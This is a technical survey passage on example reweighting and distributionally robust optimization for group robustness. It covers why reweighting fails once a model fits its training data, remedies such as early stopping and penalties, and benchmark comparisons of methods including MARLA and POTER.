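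An example with 100 bird photos, each labeled 1 or −1, shows what this means for a minority. The bird's shape is a feature equal to half the label. The background is a feature equal to the label in 95 photos and to its opposite in the other five, which are the minority. Each photo also has a feature of size $\sqrt{10}$ that no other photo shares, which lets the model memorize that photo.

Each score is the prediction multiplied by the true label, so a positive score means the prediction is correct, and a perfect fit scores 1. ERM ends with a score of 1 on all 100 training photos. On new photos, whose private features were not in the training data, it scores 0.89 for the majority and −0.10 for the minority, so it gets every new minority photo wrong. Giving the five minority photos half of the total weight leads to exactly the same scores.

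### Classification and neural networks

The logistic loss used in classification never reaches zero, so the parameters keep growing and only their direction settles. For linear models, Zhai and colleagues prove that this direction is the max-margin classifier, which keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the boundary. The example weights don't affect this direction, provided they stay above some positive level.

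The shape of the loss explains why. If an example has margin $m$ (the score times the label), its weighted loss for large $m$ is approximately

$$q\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log q)}$$

A weight of 10 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by 2.3. This shift matters when margins are around 1 but becomes negligible as the margins grow without limit.

The argument extends to very wide neural networks because their parameters barely change in training, so they behave almost like linear models. With the squared loss, the predictions of the reweighted network and the ERM network become identical as the width grows. For classification, the linear approximation becomes inaccurate as the parameters grow, so the proof for wide networks requires a penalty on the size of the parameters.

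These assumptions exclude most of the networks in the experiments. The theorem covers wide, fully connected networks with smooth activation functions, trained to convergence by gradient descent. A ResNet-50 is convolutional, and its activation function is not smooth. Adam, which Michel and colleagues used for the learner in parametric DRO, rescales each parameter's update separately, so its steps can leave the span of the data.

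Still, the prediction agrees with what Sagawa and colleagues saw on CelebA, where Group DRO and ERM had the same worst-group accuracy after training to convergence. The adversary's capacity also makes no difference when the theorem applies, since a linear adversary and a free one lead to the same model, which has memorized any wrong labels.

### Ways to make the weights matter

The table continues the 100-photo example, using gradient steps of size 0.1.

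| Training | Score on new majority photos | Score on new minority photos |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, until it fits | 0.89 | −0.10 |
| Half the weight on the minority, until it fits | 0.89 | −0.10 |
| Same weights, stopped after 10 steps | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Same weights, weak penalty (μ = 0.1) | 0.73 | −0.06 |
| Same weights, strong penalty (μ = 1) | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| ERM on five photos from each group | 0.20 | 0.20 |
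| ERM after adding 90 new minority photos | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Early stopping works because the weights affect the order in which the model learns features. With half the weight on each group, the background predicts the label no better than chance, so the first step uses only the shape and the private features. The model then gradually goes back to using the background, and from the 23rd step it gets new minority photos wrong again.

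*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows the same effect in a small convolutional network trained on four digit classes, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. Without reweighting, the network told the two common classes apart by step 40 and the two rare ones only around step 183. With reweighting, it learned all four at a similar pace, by about step 70.

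In the simplified model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the data. If common classes are ten times larger than rare ones, distinctions between rare classes take about $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times as long to learn as distinctions between common ones. Suitable weights remove this delay but don't change what the network eventually learns. This explains how fast a network fits classes known in advance, but a learned adversary also has to find the neglected group before the learner memorizes it.

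The penalty in the table adds $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss. Zhai and colleagues prove that if the training loss can still fall below $\varepsilon$, a wide network's predictions differ from ERM's by at most the order of $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so a weak penalty doesn't help. In the example, the weak penalty leaves training scores of 0.83 for the majority and 0.90 for the minority, and the model still misclassifies new minority photos. The strong penalty corrects these errors, but only by lowering the training scores to 0.30 and 0.52.

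Subsampling removes majority examples instead of lowering their weights. This changes the span of the data, so even ERM trained to convergence reaches a different solution. The drawback is that most of the data goes unused.

The weights can also stay relevant if the loss falls as $m^{-\alpha}$ instead of exponentially. A weight of $q$ then has the same effect as dividing the margin $m$ by $q^{1/\alpha}$, however large the margin grows. Logit adjustment, another option, changes the model's scores inside the loss so that small groups or classes must reach larger margins. According to Zhai and colleagues, this changes the final classifier only if the adjustment multiplies the scores; adding to them affects just the path towards it.

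### Reweighting only the last layer

The last layer of a network often has fewer parameters than there are training examples. It then usually can't fit everything, so the weights decide which errors it makes. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out the best weight for two classes with normally distributed features and a squared loss. If the rare class has share $\pi$ and there are $\delta$ parameters per example, each rare example should have the weight

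$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

relative to a common one. The first term is the usual choice, which balances the classes. With $\pi=0.2$ and five examples per parameter ($\delta=0.2$), the usual weight is 4 but the best one is 7. Once $\delta$ reaches 0.4, no finite weight equalizes the two error rates.

In this setting, reweighting beats subsampling. If the class centres are four standard deviations apart, the formulas of Stromberg and colleagues give a worst-class error of 5.5% with the best weight and 9.1% after subsampling the common class to the size of the rare one. Subsampling does worse because it leaves fewer examples per parameter.

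*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports better worst-group accuracy than Group DRO while using fewer group labels, and suggests that training a full network on weighted data may not always be necessary.

### What the learned-adversary papers did

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* describes two ways around the objection: heavy regularization with early stopping, and subsampling. Setlur and colleagues write that they used both techniques for their method and the baselines. They also note that BR-DRO's adversary gets better at identifying the minority as training goes on, but by then the weights have little effect under the usual loss. They suggest a loss with a polynomial tail, but didn't test one.

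Parametric DRO and RP-DRO rely on Minmax stopping, which can select a checkpoint from before the learner has fitted all the training data. Michel and colleagues consider this stopping rule a major reason for the success of their adversaries. AGRO also selects a checkpoint, based on accuracy on the groups it found. BR-DRO comes closest to last-layer reweighting, since its adversary takes the learner's last-layer features as input, but it still trains the whole learner.

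The objection may not apply to ARL, because its learner is probably too small to fit every example in the Adult census dataset. The learner would need about 600 input columns to have as many parameters as Adult has examples, and the dataset has far fewer, even with one column per category. However, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* cites a criticism by Chakrabarti that ARL may lose track of some subgroups because the pattern of unfairness changes during training.

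These measures are enough to explain why the experiments could find gains that the theorem rules out at convergence. The gains come from combining the weights with a stopping rule or a penalty. The original argument for DRO still doesn't hold, because a network that fits all the training data has already minimized the worst-case training loss over every reweighting, and it may still fail on new minority examples.

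Zhai and colleagues also doubt that early stopping is a general solution, because earlier benchmark studies found that these methods rarely beat ERM in realistic applications even when training was stopped early. BR-DRO's results on satellite images and tissue slides are consistent with those findings.

### Why generated examples fall outside the theorem

By the theorem, the training examples and the starting parameters determine the final model, and a generator changes the examples. In the 100-photo case, adding 90 minority photos, each with its own private feature and a correct label, raises the score on new photos to 0.83 for both groups, without early stopping or a penalty. Exact copies of the five existing minority photos would have no effect, because copying a photo is the same as raising its weight.

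This objection therefore doesn't apply to GAS-DRO and the transport methods. Zhai and colleagues list data augmentation and pretraining as promising directions, the latter because it changes the starting point. But a large learner also fits any wrong labels the generator produces, so falling outside the theorem's scope doesn't guarantee a better model.

### Where learned adversaries stand in 2026

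Recent comparisons on the standard image and text benchmarks provide little evidence about learned adversaries, because the most useful ones leave them out. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared their method, MARLA, with 24 others, none of which has a learned adversary. In one of their tests, no method could use group labels, even to choose the final model. The table shows worst-group accuracy for methods that they ran themselves and selected by worst-class accuracy. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays.

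| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 | 63.2 | 66.4 | 41.7 |
| CVaR | 75.5 | 60.2 | 62.9 | 48.2 | 50.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2 | 48.3 | 51.0 | 65.1 | 60.4 |
| Classifier retraining | 76.3 | 69.6 | 67.8 | 65.4 | 74.6 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 89.0 | 73.7 | 64.4 | 63.8 | 75.8 |
| MARLA | 90.1 | 82.8 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 75.3 |

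The last three methods start from an ordinary trained model and adjust only its final layer. They have the three highest scores on every dataset except MultiNLI. CVaR scores 18 points below ERM on MultiNLI, and on intensive-care records it scores 38.3% against ERM's 72.1%. Outperforming CVaR, as most of the learned adversaries did, is therefore a weak test.

MARLA is close to the free adversary in one respect. If the ordinary model gives the recorded label probability $p_i$, example $i$ gets a weight proportional to

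$$e^{\gamma(1-p_i)}$$

This is the free adversary's formula with $1-p_i$ as the loss and $1/\gamma$ as the temperature. MARLA restricts the learner instead, correcting the model's scores only along the few directions in which the features of the heavily weighted examples vary most. When Gourabathina and colleagues removed this restriction and retrained the whole final layer, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.1% to 82.0% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 56.4% on CheXpert. Limiting the learner's response may therefore be an alternative to limiting the adversary, though MARLA can still upweight examples with wrong labels.

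They also tested the case where only some groups are known, a natural setting for a learned adversary. On CivilComments, they selected models using only the groups for comments that mention Muslims, then measured accuracy across all identities. Worst-group accuracy was 65.2% for MARLA, 63.3% for Group DRO, 56.2% for CVaR and 48.0% for ERM.

The published scores of RP-DRO, BR-DRO and AGRO can't be compared directly, because the papers chose their final models by different rules. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) avoids this problem by choosing every method's final model by worst-group accuracy, though this requires group labels for the validation data.

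*Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (2026) reports that its method outperforms ARL on face images. But that method is designed to reduce differences between groups, while ARL is designed to help the worst-off group, so the result doesn't show which gives better worst-group accuracy.

Learned weights can also help the learner rather than oppose it. In *LiLAW*, Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) weight examples using only three trainable numbers, which they adjust to lower the loss on validation data. They report better accuracy with noisy labels but didn't test on the worst-group benchmarks.

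### Optimal-transport reweighting under label noise

POTER, the method of Jo and colleagues, addresses neglected groups and wrong labels together. It starts with a reference set of correctly labeled validation photos from the neglected groups. A pretrained network converts all the photos to features. Within each class, POTER then computes an optimal transport plan from the training distribution to the reference distribution.

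This calculation gives each training photo a number $f_i$, its dual potential, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that photo had slightly more weight. Photos that resemble an underrepresented part of the reference set have low values. The weights are proportional to

$$e^{-f_i/\tau}$$

which again has the form of the free adversary's solution, with $-f_i$ in place of the loss. The learner then trains once on the weighted data. A landbird on land with the wrong label "waterbird" has a high loss, but it looks unlike the real waterbirds on land in the reference set, so POTER gives it a low weight.

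Jo and colleagues tested four methods using the same label-noise protocol. AFR retrains the last layer with more weight on examples the first model handled badly, and KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing neighbouring examples. The table shows worst-group accuracy with clean labels and with 30% of training labels flipped at random.

| Method | Waterbirds, clean | Waterbirds, 30% | CelebA, clean | CelebA, 30% | CivilComments, clean | CivilComments, 30% |
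|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 52.2 | 89.3 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 50.1 |
| AFR | 88.3 | 52.9 | 80.9 | 58.8 | 66.2 | 63.3 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 70.2 | 69.6 | 62.9 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 78.2 | 71.0 | 63.1 |

POTER's advantage under noise is large on the two image datasets and absent on CivilComments. When 60% of the labels in the small Waterbirds groups were wrong, POTER still reached 78.3%. In CivilComments, toxic comments are the rare class, and Jo and colleagues suggest that AFR's class balancing already deals with most of the problem.

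With the same features and reference set, weights based on the distance to the nearest reference photos reached only 76.7% on clean Waterbirds data, so similarity to the reference set isn't enough on its own. Many training photos can be close to the same few reference photos, and plain distances give all of them high weights. Optimal transport divides a fixed amount of reference weight among them.

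POTER uses information that a learned adversary lacks, but it doesn't need much. With about 60 reference photos it reached 89.8% on Waterbirds, and with 30% of the reference labels wrong it reached 82.5%. It also did nearly as well when the reference was the whole validation set without group labels. But that set contains almost equal numbers of each type of bird on land and on water, so it still shows which combinations the training data lacks.

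POTER is a reweighting method, so it is also open to the objection of Zhai and colleagues. On Waterbirds, Jo and colleagues trained the learner with a weight decay of 1.0, a hundred times the value they used on CelebA, and they selected models by worst-group validation accuracy on every benchmark. Their results therefore also depend on weight decay and model selection, not only on the example weights.

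POTER's weights differ widely between photos in the same group, so a method can weight examples individually without letting noise determine the weights. Jo and colleagues cite AGRO but didn't run it or any other learned adversary, so it is unknown whether limiting the adversary's capacity would give similar protection against the same noise.
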